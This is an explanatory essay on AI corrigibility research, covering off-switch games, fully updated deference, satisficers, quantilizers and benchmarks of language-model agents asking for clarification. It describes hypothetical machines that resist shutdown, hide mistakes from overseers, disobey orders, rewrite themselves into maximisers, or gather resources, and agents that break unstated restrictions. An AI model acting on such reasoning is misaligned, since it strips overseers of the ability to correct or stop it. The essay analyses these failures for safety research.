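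Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor for help and needs no probabilities for different worlds. They score each step by the chance of getting through it without catastrophe, and multiply these chances together. A 99.9% chance per step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. So as the task gets longer, the total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's has to approach zero, not just the average risk per step.

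One proof shows that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The agent can ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophe if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and if acts that are safe in one situation are almost as safe in similar ones. For example, a 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray probably carry about the same risk of cancer.

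In the 2025 version of the method, the agent predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for a past case where the mentor did exactly that. If the closest such case is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random, even in familiar situations, to improve its predictions. A wrong prediction in a familiar situation does little harm, because the mentor has chosen the same act in almost the same circumstances. For longer tasks the agent requires a closer match, so the harm per mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows.

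Plaut and colleagues prove that this agent also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor would, even when mistakes can't be undone. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes every choice from then on. An agent that falls into a trap therefore gets no credit for doing the best it can afterward, whereas it would under the standard in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

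The agent could take a very long time to become self-sufficient. If n numbers describe a situation and the task has T steps, the upper limit on the number of questions the agent asks grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constant factors, a task needs about 10,000 steps for this limit to fall to 10% of steps when n = 1, and about 10²² steps when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say the method isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a record of past data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

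The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which means always recognising when it is somewhere unfamiliar. Nobody knows how to build a system that does this reliably. The agent also needs a mentor who is always available and answers before the agent acts. Even then, it is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so if the mentor takes over wells, the agent will too.

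*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns to agents that weigh every computable world. Its agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty about the world makes pursuing reward risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the best of several mentors shrinks towards zero. It also proves that the agent, when acting on its own, doesn't cause any given event with a simple enough description until a mentor has caused it. The paper leaves practical approximations to future work, along with ways to stop the agent from creating unsafe successors, which could gather resources without being bound by the agent's caution.

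If no mentor is available, an agent may still be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives its agent this option, along with a policy that already works well in familiar situations. The agent abstains when a situation is too unfamiliar, and learns only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic. If its situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average shortfall shrinks towards zero, except for a part that depends on how often it meets very unfamiliar situations. This approach suits a medical program that can leave a difficult scan for a doctor, but it doesn't help a machine whose only well is about to run dry, because doing nothing won't secure another supply.

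## Does uncertainty about what people want make a machine defer to them?

Just as a mentor can help an agent that doesn't know which acts are dangerous, people can help a machine that doesn't know what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to work out when a machine would accept that help. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

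The robot in the game wants whatever the person wants, but isn't sure what that is. It can switch itself off, propose an action and wait, or act without giving the person a chance to stop it. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Let U be the act's value to the person, and count switching off as 0. A rational person who knows U allows the act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), and

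E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the better alternative to waiting, which is either acting at once or switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem about free information.

Suppose the robot with the stack of timber thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner considers the timber rubbish, which makes burning it worth +10, and a 40% chance that the owner wants it, which makes burning it worth −20. Burning without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot asks, the owner agrees only when burning is worth +10, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

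An owner who gives the wrong answer 5% of the time approves 95% of the good fires and 5% of the bad ones, so asking is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more certain that the timber is rubbish.

| Chance that the timber is rubbish | Burn at once | Switch off | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
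| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

When the robot is 99% sure the timber is unwanted, it burns it without asking the fallible owner, because a mistaken "no" would now lose more on average than a bad fire. It asks this owner only when its confidence is between about 9.5% and 97.4%, and below that range it switches itself off. Higher stakes make it more willing to ask. If burning wanted timber loses 200 instead of 20, a robot that is 99% sure gets an average of 7.9 by burning at once and 9.3 by asking.

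Asking is useful only if the answer depends on what the owner wants. If the owner decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth half as much as burning, so it is never better than both alternatives. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

Designers could make the robot ask more often by making it less confident than its evidence warrants. In the last row of the table, that would lose 0.3 per decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows when the robot has more acts to choose from, and they advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. But 0.3 is a small loss to accept if the designers suspect that the robot's 99% is itself a mistake. Making the robot too confident is worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) warns against building machines on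 learning methods that ignore uncertainty, because a machine that is certain has no reason to keep its off switch when people are fallible.

### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that deferring is different from learning. A robot that defers has to accept the human's answer, while a robot that only learns the answer can still act against it.

In Neth's example, a robot assistant thinks a hotel booking is equally likely to have any value to its user between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking a user whose answers are always right is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more. But an answer could mislead the robot if it mishears, or if the user is lying or self-deceived. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, the robot books without asking.

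Suppose the chance is 2% and the robot hears a "no". It now thinks there is about a 16% chance that the user really wants the hotel, and booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. So it would book anyway. Good's theorem guarantees that hearing the answer does this robot no harm, but not that the answer will change anything. (Agents that violate the theorem's conditions may not even want to hear it.)

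That may be acceptable for a hotel. Neth also considers a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would approve, and doubts their answers enough, it goes ahead without asking. Whether people can stop it depends on the beliefs its designers gave it. This weakens much of the game's appeal, since designers make the robot unsure because they can't specify in advance what people want.

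Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that infers a person's preferences from a long series of orders and then does what it thinks the person would like best. They prove that the ideal robot of this kind obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it disobeys orders it thinks are mistakes, which serves the person better. In their simulations, the robot obeys less and less as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best choice. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it takes longer to learn what they want.

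### Preferences the machine never considered

These robots do well by disobeying only because they have roughly the right idea of what people might care about. When Milli and colleagues tested a robot that ignored some features that mattered to the person, it obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Another robot, which considered irrelevant features as well as the right ones, obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

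For example, if the timber robot assumes that its owner cares only about tidiness and money, it can't make sense of an order to keep rotten planks from a grandfather's barn, so it treats the order as an error. A robot that allows for sentimental value can take the order as evidence of what the owner wants. Milli and colleagues suggest a test based on this difference, in which the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks whether its model of the person could have explained them. If the model often couldn't, the robot keeps obeying.

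*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm can result when a robot considers the wrong set of candidates for what a person wants. The robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe that the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. The robot is still unsure what the person wants, but both possibilities are better than 1, so no order could make it choose the safe act. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, they would be better off without the robot.

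Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The person does better if the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The person can then order the safe act and, after that, a shutdown, which yields 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average.

Even if a faulty robot obeys the shutdown command, it may find a way to avoid the situation in which people can give it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working well. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expects to lose, any small gain from avoiding the switch, such as a chance to reuse its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, carefully checked piece of code, since the switch exists for cases where everything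 else has failed.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the owner knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

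| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI does better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. It bypasses a perfectly rational person who shares its goal because that person would refuse legacy code on version 1.0, where the code works.

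The AI could solve the problem by telling the person whether the code is legacy or modern. The person could then make the right choice every time, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions.

Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person somewhat more information, or the AI somewhat less, can reduce how often the AI should defer. In the file example, if the person doesn't know the version either, the AI loses nothing by always asking, because the person's best policy is to approve everything, for an average payoff of 0.5. Once the person learns the version and starts refusing, the AI has a reason to stop asking about legacy code. The person loses little real control, though, because they had been approving everything before.

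### Once the machine has learned enough

Deference may end when the machine has nothing left to learn. This objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and the standard account is Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. For example, a machine thinks that one of three goals is right and starts pursuing the first. When people reach for its off switch, it concludes that the right goal is either the second or the third, with equal probability.

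Suppose a compromise between those two goals would be worth 4 whichever goal is right. If the machine shuts down, people will pursue the right goal themselves, less skilfully than the machine could, and the result will be worth 6, so it shuts down. But it might also be able to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for a value of 9. If so, it resists shutdown because it expects to learn the right goal later.

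Designers can't easily prevent this by making people hard to learn from. If the machine believes that human behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal, it never has a reason to defer. It acts on the average of the remaining possible goals, as the timber robot does when there is nobody to ask.

A defender of the approach can reply that a machine that is right about these values should stay on, because people would get 9 instead of 6. Its refusal to switch off does harm only if it is wrong about what they want, perhaps because the true goal was never among its candidates. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It might ask about the colour, which it is unsure of, but it has no doubt that it should make paperclips.

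Arbital accepts that a machine whose learning reliably led it to human values would need no off switch, but says that, as of 2017, nobody had a workable formal proposal for such a machine. So the two sides agree about what the machine would do but disagree about how likely it is to learn the right thing. That is a serious problem for using uncertainty as the last safeguard, because people need the switch most when the learning has gone wrong. Uncertainty could still be useful before then. If studying people were slow or unreliable enough to make staying on worth less than 6, the machine would shut down.

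*Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) proposes an agent that tries not to learn its own goal. Part of its utility function is hidden, and it incurs a penalty for learning about that part. People who correct its behaviour reveal something about the hidden part, so the agent tries to behave in ways that nobody will want to correct. This also gives it a reason to hide its mistakes. Garcia argues that a large enough penalty makes deception not worth the risk unless the agent is certain of success, but admits that the agent might instead try to change what people want.

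### Spying and stockpiling

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that pressing the switch is the only source of information in their game. If there were others, the robot might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide. For the 60% robot in the table, certain knowledge is worth 6 and asking the fallible owner is worth 5.3. If it could become certain by reading the owner's diary, it would give up as much as 0.7 to do so. That loss includes the owner's dislike of spying, as long as the robot knows about it.

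A machine may also gather resources while it waits to find out what people want. The driver who expected a call from the office paid a toll to take the road with more villages, and a machine that expects to learn people's wishes has the same kind of reason to collect money, energy and computing power. This is true even if the machine cares only about people's wishes.

The machine's uncertainty can also restrain it if it considers that people might object. Suppose a reserve is worth 7 if people don't mind the machine having it and −8 if they do, and the machine thinks there is a 20% chance that they mind. Taking the reserve without asking is worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 8 = 4, while asking a reliable person first is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. A machine that never considers an objection values the reserve at 7 and has no reason to ask. Uncertainty about whether people want it to have resources therefore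 encourages this machine to ask first, even though uncertainty about what they want to do with those resources encourages it to gather them.

### Situations the designers didn't foresee

A machine can also be careful when there is nobody to ask. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the goal itself. A designer chooses rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind, so the machine considers every reward function that would have led to good behaviour in those situations.

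"Inverse Reward Design" uses a grid world called Lavaland. The designer tests the robot on maps of dirt and grass, where it should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The real map is also 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. A robot that takes its reward literally may drive straight through the lava. A robot that treats its reward as evidence of what the designer wants infers that any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so it doesn't know whether lava is good or bad.

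Uncertainty about the lava's value isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose a short cut across lava saves 4 points' worth of driving, and the lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. The short cut is worth 4 on average, so a robot that maximizes expected value takes it. If the robot could ask the designer first, it would, because it could then cross only if the lava was good, which is worth 0.5 × 14 = 7 on average. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because the short cut could be worth −6.

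Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning for this reason. Their robot avoided the lava in the simpler versions of the task, even when it had no direct indicator of lava. It did worse when the designer's reward was based on labels that classified every square as dirt, grass or target. Using those labels instead of the raw observations made it harder for the robot to infer what the designer wanted and how uncertain to be about it. In another version, two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, and the robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

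This robot also avoids pleasant surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be needed.

The robot's caution also depends on what it compares each plan with, because rewards have no natural zero. If the designers set the value of the starting point to 0, a very unsure robot stays where it is. If they set the value of its average behaviour on the test maps to 0, it tries to repeat that behaviour. The second choice worked best in Lavaland, where the new maps were much like the test maps.

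### How often do AI agents ask?

Recent experiments measure whether AI agents built on language models ask for clarification when their instructions are unclear. They don't test whether the agents would accept shutdown, and an agent that doesn't ask may be acting out of habit, without weighing the value of an answer.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, for 100 sessions each, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two models that asked did so late, on average 43% and 50% of the way through their work.

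Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AM-Bench*, with 48 tasks, five models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools). They wrote seven versions of each task. One was complete, and the other six each had one part (the goal, the background information or the restrictions) either ambiguous or missing. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table compares the complete version with the three that left something out.

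| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

Agents often stopped, sometimes to ask, when their instructions didn't state the goal. But when only the restrictions were missing, they seldom checked, finished as often as ever, and nearly always broke the rules they hadn't been told about. Huang and colleagues didn't reply to agents during the runs, but estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked had received the complete instructions. The share of runs that finished the task and followed the restrictions would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were. Like Carey's faulty robot, the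 agents didn't ask about things they hadn't thought to doubt.

How often agents asked depended strongly on the harness, not only on how much they had been told. Across the six unclear versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the others, although the models and tasks were the same.

An agent that succeeds at an unclear request may have guessed what the user wanted. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 tasks in which an agent must choose an item on a website based on an unclear request. Four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose, and the agent had received an answer that settled the choice in only 3. Guessing worked less well in *AmbiBench* (2026), where a phone-operating agent that couldn't ask questions completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous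 ones. A weaker agent that could ask questions did better on the ambiguous tasks.

Training can change the habit. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent could reach 100% on that measure by questioning every instruction, so *CLEAT* also tested whether its agent could tell vague instructions from clear ones. The agent made the right decision about 84% of the time, more often than any of the comparison methods.

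## Does aiming for "good enough" end the pursuit of more?

An agent that asks questions or plans for the worst case still looks for the best act by its own rule. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people usually use a simpler method, which he called satisficing. They set a standard, look at options one at a time and take the first that meets it. He thought that real organisms lack the information and computing power to find the best option, as *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) recounts. A satisficer with several aims sets a level for each and accepts an option only if it meets them all.

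Suppose a used van's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A buyer who will accept any van rated at least 0.9 looks at ten vans on average. A buyer with a standard of 0.99 looks at a hundred, and one with a standard of 1 never stops looking. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports a similar result in a model of learning, where exploration doesn't settle if the standard is too high.

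A buyer who wants the best result after subtracting the cost of searching may behave just like the satisficer. If the best van so far has quality a, another look improves on it by (1 − a)²/2 on average, so the buyer stops once that gain is less than the cost of a look. At a cost of 0.005, the stopping point is 0.9, and this buyer also looks at ten vans on average. But if the cost falls to half a millionth, the stopping point rises to 0.999 and the buyer looks at a thousand vans on average, while the satisficer still looks at ten.

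*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) attributes the second buyer's rule to Simon. Its agents stop planning when the gain from further planning isn't worth the effort. The economist Reinhard Selten, who developed Simon's ideas, warned that bounded rationality "should not be confused with optimization under cognitive constraints". The distinction matters for a powerful machine because further planning may take it very little effort.

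In 1956 Simon described an imaginary animal that needs only food. It wanders until it finds some, eats, and rests until it is hungry again. If one spot in a thousand has food and the animal can check 10,000 spots before it starves, about one search in 22,000 ends in starvation. A bigger store of food would reduce that risk, but the animal does nothing about it. The tank-filling machine lacks this restraint. The restraint can weaken, though, if the standard for "good enough" rises. Simon expected people to raise their standards when good options are easy to find, and a machine that did so after every easy success could end up searching almost as hard as a maximiser.

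### Three rules under one name

People use "satisficing" for at least three rules. Suppose the tank-filling machine is 99.9% sure that its tank is full. It could stop there, add a bucket to reach 99.95%, or take over the town's water supply to reach 99.999%. The tank is worth 1 if full and 0 if not, and the standard for "good enough" is 0.99.

| Rule | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Accept any act whose expected utility reaches the standard | Any of the three |
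| Maximise the probability of reaching the standard | Takes over the water supply |
| Stop searching at the first acceptable act | Whichever it considers first |

An agent following the second rule again pursues certainty endlessly. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out that such an agent maximises an ordinary utility function, worth 1 if the result reaches the standard and 0 if it doesn't. Lowering the standard from a full tank to a half-full one wouldn't help, because the machine could still become slightly surer that the tank is half full.

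The first rule allows the machine to stop but doesn't require it to. If it breaks ties at random, its behaviour depends on how many of the acceptable plans involve taking things. The designers could add a tie-breaker, such as using the least water, but then most of the restraint would come from the tie-breaker, which would have to measure the right thing. They also have to leave some room for doubt, because a standard of 1 never lets the machine stop. With a standard of 0.99, it can stop when it is 99.9% sure of success.

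The third rule limits how long the machine searches for a plan, but not how much it acquires by carrying the plan out. If the machine considers simple local plans first, it will probably stop at a modest one. But if it first considers taking over the water supply, it will do that without checking whether a more modest plan would have been enough.

### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (October 2011), the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a restrained satisficer might not stay restrained. His example is an agent that follows the first rule. It values each paperclip equally and is satisfied with an expected nine, so it can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten.

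A satisficer has to find some act that meets its standard. If it can rewrite its own code, one option is to become a maximiser, because a paperclip maximiser expects to make at least as many paperclips as an otherwise identical satisficer, unless others punish it for being a maximiser. If the best plan for making paperclips is complicated but rewriting the code is easy, the satisficer can meet its standard by rewriting itself and leaving the rest to its successor.

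A commenter gives an example in which an agent can meet its standard only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, who also wants an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a fair coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because they meet her standard, so her expected total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so Sally turns herself into one before the toss.

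She wouldn't need to if she could commit to a whole plan in advance. The plan "refuse the 9" already gives her an expected payoff of nine. In this game that makes her act like a maximiser, but in a game with several good enough plans she could still choose a modest one.

Another commenter asks why an agent that already expects to meet its standard would change. Armstrong replies that becoming a maximiser would also meet the standard, whereas staying the same might not. This reply shows only that the rule permits the change, which is a weaker claim than the title's. The agent has a reason to change only when it cannot otherwise meet its standard, as in Sally's case. An ambitious standard is therefore dangerous because it both rules out modest plans and makes a maximiser look useful.

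A satisficer could also build a maximiser to do the work instead of modifying itself. One commenter worries that the maximiser would keep gathering resources after the satisficer was satisfied. Another thinks a satisficer might prefer small requests, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition.

Armstrong also considered requiring the agent never to let its expected utility fall below the standard in future. He concluded that it would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the standard. An agent that is exactly 90% sure of ten paperclips only just meets the standard, and a recount could put it below. It therefore has to refuse free information, which I. J. Good's agent always accepts. It does stop gathering, but it would never learn that it had failed.

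### Gambling to reach a target

A target can make an agent reckless with what it has. Suppose an agent has 50 units, needs 100 by tomorrow, and cares about nothing else. It will accept a fair double-or-nothing bet, because the bet raises its chance of success from zero to 50%. Once it has 100, it will refuse the same bet, which could then only lower its chance of success.

Risk aversion makes some agents save, but an agent with a target may seek or avoid risk, depending on which side of the target it is on. If the choice is between a certain 60 and an even chance of 10 or 110, which also averages 60, an agent that needs 100 takes the gamble, and one that needs 50 takes the certain 60.

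Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how such an agent should bet in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). If every bet is fair, an agent that starts with 50 can't have more than a 50% chance of reaching 100 under any system, since that would raise its average wealth above 50. If the odds are against it, the best strategy is "bold play", which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. An even-money bet at a roulette wheel with one zero wins 18 times in 37, so staking all 50 at once succeeds 48.6% of the time. Staking 1 at a time until the money reaches 100 or runs out succeeds only about 6.3% of the time, because it takes many more bets and the house has the advantage on each one.

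Biologists have used the same reasoning for animals close to starvation. A small bird that needs four more seeds to survive the night and has time for one more feeding will die if it picks a place that always has three. A place with either none or six gives it an even chance of surviving. If it needs only two seeds, it should pick the sure three. In 1990 Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested this on yellow-eyed juncos by letting them choose between a fixed number of seeds and a varying number with the same average. The birds preferred the fixed number at 19°C and the varying number at 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm. But Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the later evidence in 2013 and found little general support for the rule across species.

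Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had language models play slot machines, and the models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes. Because the models gained both freedoms, the result can't show that having a target caused the extra bankruptcies. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, suspect that the models were partly just continuing their earlier pattern of bets.

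The first version of satisficing can gamble for a different reason. A commenter on Armstrong's argument notes that a plan with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so it meets a standard of nine expected paperclips even though it is practically certain to make none. The commenter suggests capping the paperclips that count at nine before taking the average, which makes the plan nearly worthless. This prevents the gamble, but an agent that maximises the capped average would again count and recount its nine paperclips.

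### Drawing from the better ordinary acts

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) offers a more exact rule. It starts with the probability γ(a) that a trusted source, such as a person, would choose each act a. The agent ranks the acts by expected utility and keeps them from the top down until their combined probability under γ reaches a fraction q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to γ. When q is 1, the agent imitates the source, and as q shrinks, it gets closer to picking the best act the source might ever take.

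Suppose a trusted operator fills the tank with the water at hand 90% of the time, fetches a spare pump first 9.9% of the time, and takes over the town's supply 0.1% of the time. The machine ranks taking over the supply highest and fetching the spare pump second.

| q | Water at hand | Spare pump | Takes over the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
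| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Taking over ranks first whether it raises the chance of success by a billionth or by a half. The operator's reluctance to take over is what holds the machine back. This machine also nearly always fetches the spare pump, which the operator seldom does, so quantilizing can make mild acquisition much more common while limiting the extreme kind.

The limit follows from the way the agent draws. The acts it keeps have a combined probability of q under the source, so drawing from them multiplies each act's probability by 1/q, and every other act's probability falls to zero. No act becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If h(a) is the harm from act a, and is never negative, then

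expected harm = Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × h(a)

where Q(a) is the agent's probability of choosing a. The sum on the right is the source's own expected harm. If the source has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an agent with q at 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Nobody has to know which acts are harmful for this to hold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that quantilizing is the best rule with this guarantee. An agent that may raise each act's probability only 1/q times gets the most utility by using the whole allowance on the acts it ranks highest.

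MIRI also uses the bound to answer Armstrong's point that building a maximiser is often a good way to satisfice. A quantilizer would rarely build one if the trusted source would hardly ever do so.

The bound is useful only if the source is already very safe. One chance in ten thousand is small for a single decision, but an agent that makes a thousand such decisions a day could cause a disaster about every ten days. The agent also has to draw a whole plan at once. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, each with a 1% chance under the source, so that all three together have a one-in-a-million chance. An agent that picks complete plans with q at 0.01 causes the disaster at most one time in ten thousand. If it picks each step separately with the same q, and ranks the harmful step highest each time, it causes the disaster every time. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated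 games and when the source's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a separate argument for limited optimisation. It proves, under its assumptions, that a capable enough maximiser of an imperfect reward causes catastrophe unless the designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. With a modest amount, an agent can still improve on present performance if something keeps it close to the policies that look best without that information. A badly specified goal can therefore be useful when a weak optimiser pursues it, even if it would be disastrous with a strong one. However, it isn't clear how to build the right kind of weak optimiser. A reply to comments on the risk-aversion proposal from Forethought describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

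### When the trusted source is a copy

Designers rarely know what a trusted person would do in every situation, so they train a model to predict it. Similarly, developers of language models train a model for reward and penalise it for moving away from a purely predictive model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a predictive model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

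Suppose the people would never cut the power to a hospital, but the imitator, which learned from a limited record of their behaviour, assigns that action a 0.1% chance in a situation unlike any in the record. That is a very good imitation by ordinary standards. But a quantilizer with q at 0.01 can make an action up to 100 times as likely as the imitator does, so it may cut the power up to 10% of the time. This limit applies to the imitator's probability, not the people's, which is zero.

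The imitator is right to give some probability to actions it hasn't seen people refuse, because it is uncertain about what they would do. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the people and gives simpler models more weight. As in Cohen and Hutter's proof about precedents, each model that fits the record has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the people will do whatever earns the most reward. The variant is less probable only because describing the event and the new goal makes it longer.

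If the extra description takes 30 bits, the twin has about a billionth of the original model's weight. The agent can then follow the twin from the event onwards for a total penalty of about 30 bits. This penalty is a standard measure of the evidence that the agent, rather than the imitator, is choosing the actions. It is hardly larger when the agent pursues reward for a million steps after the event than when it does so for a hundred.

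A quantilizer with q at 0.01 has an allowance of only about 6.6 bits, so if the imitator has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the switch, the quantilizer's chance is at most about one in ten million. The theorem is therefore a problem for loose limits, but not for every limit. However, designers can't safely relax a tight limit as the imitator improves. More data rules out only events that have now happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to the endless supply of new road conditions that surprises makers of self-driving cars.

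They also trained a language model to maximise reward while keeping it close to the predictive model Mixtral-8x7B. The predictive model tended not to rule out simple behaviour, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say present systems are too weak to show the full failure.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model gives "wait" 70% and "open the valve" 30%, and another gives "wait" 60% and "call the operator" 40%, the imitator waits 60% of the time and asks the demonstrator the other 40%. As long as the true model is among those it keeps, it never takes an action on its own more often than the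 demonstrator would. Events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator then stay very unlikely, provided the world responds the same way to both. Quantilizing from this imitator would restore the original bound, and uncertainty about people would lead the agent to ask questions instead of giving it new opportunities. But the ideal version takes too much computation to run, and they say that nobody yet has the tools to test it.

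### Language models with bounded targets

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models keep to a target when too much is as bad as too little. They told GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku to keep an internal quantity near a set level by choosing how much to consume at each step. The quantity also drifted at random. A model could correct a shortage by consuming more, but an excess only by waiting. The supply was unlimited, and the models were shown their rewards, which fell as the quantity moved away from the target. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps on each task.

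A second task had two independent quantities, each with its own target. In a third, the models harvested a renewable resource. In a fourth, they divided up to ten units per step between two goals that had no upper limit but gave diminishing returns. levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, the code and data for the tests, gives these verdicts:

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
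| Two targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Renewable resource | Partly failed | Partly failed |
| Two open-ended goals | Failed | Failed, but mostly succeeded when told to balance them |

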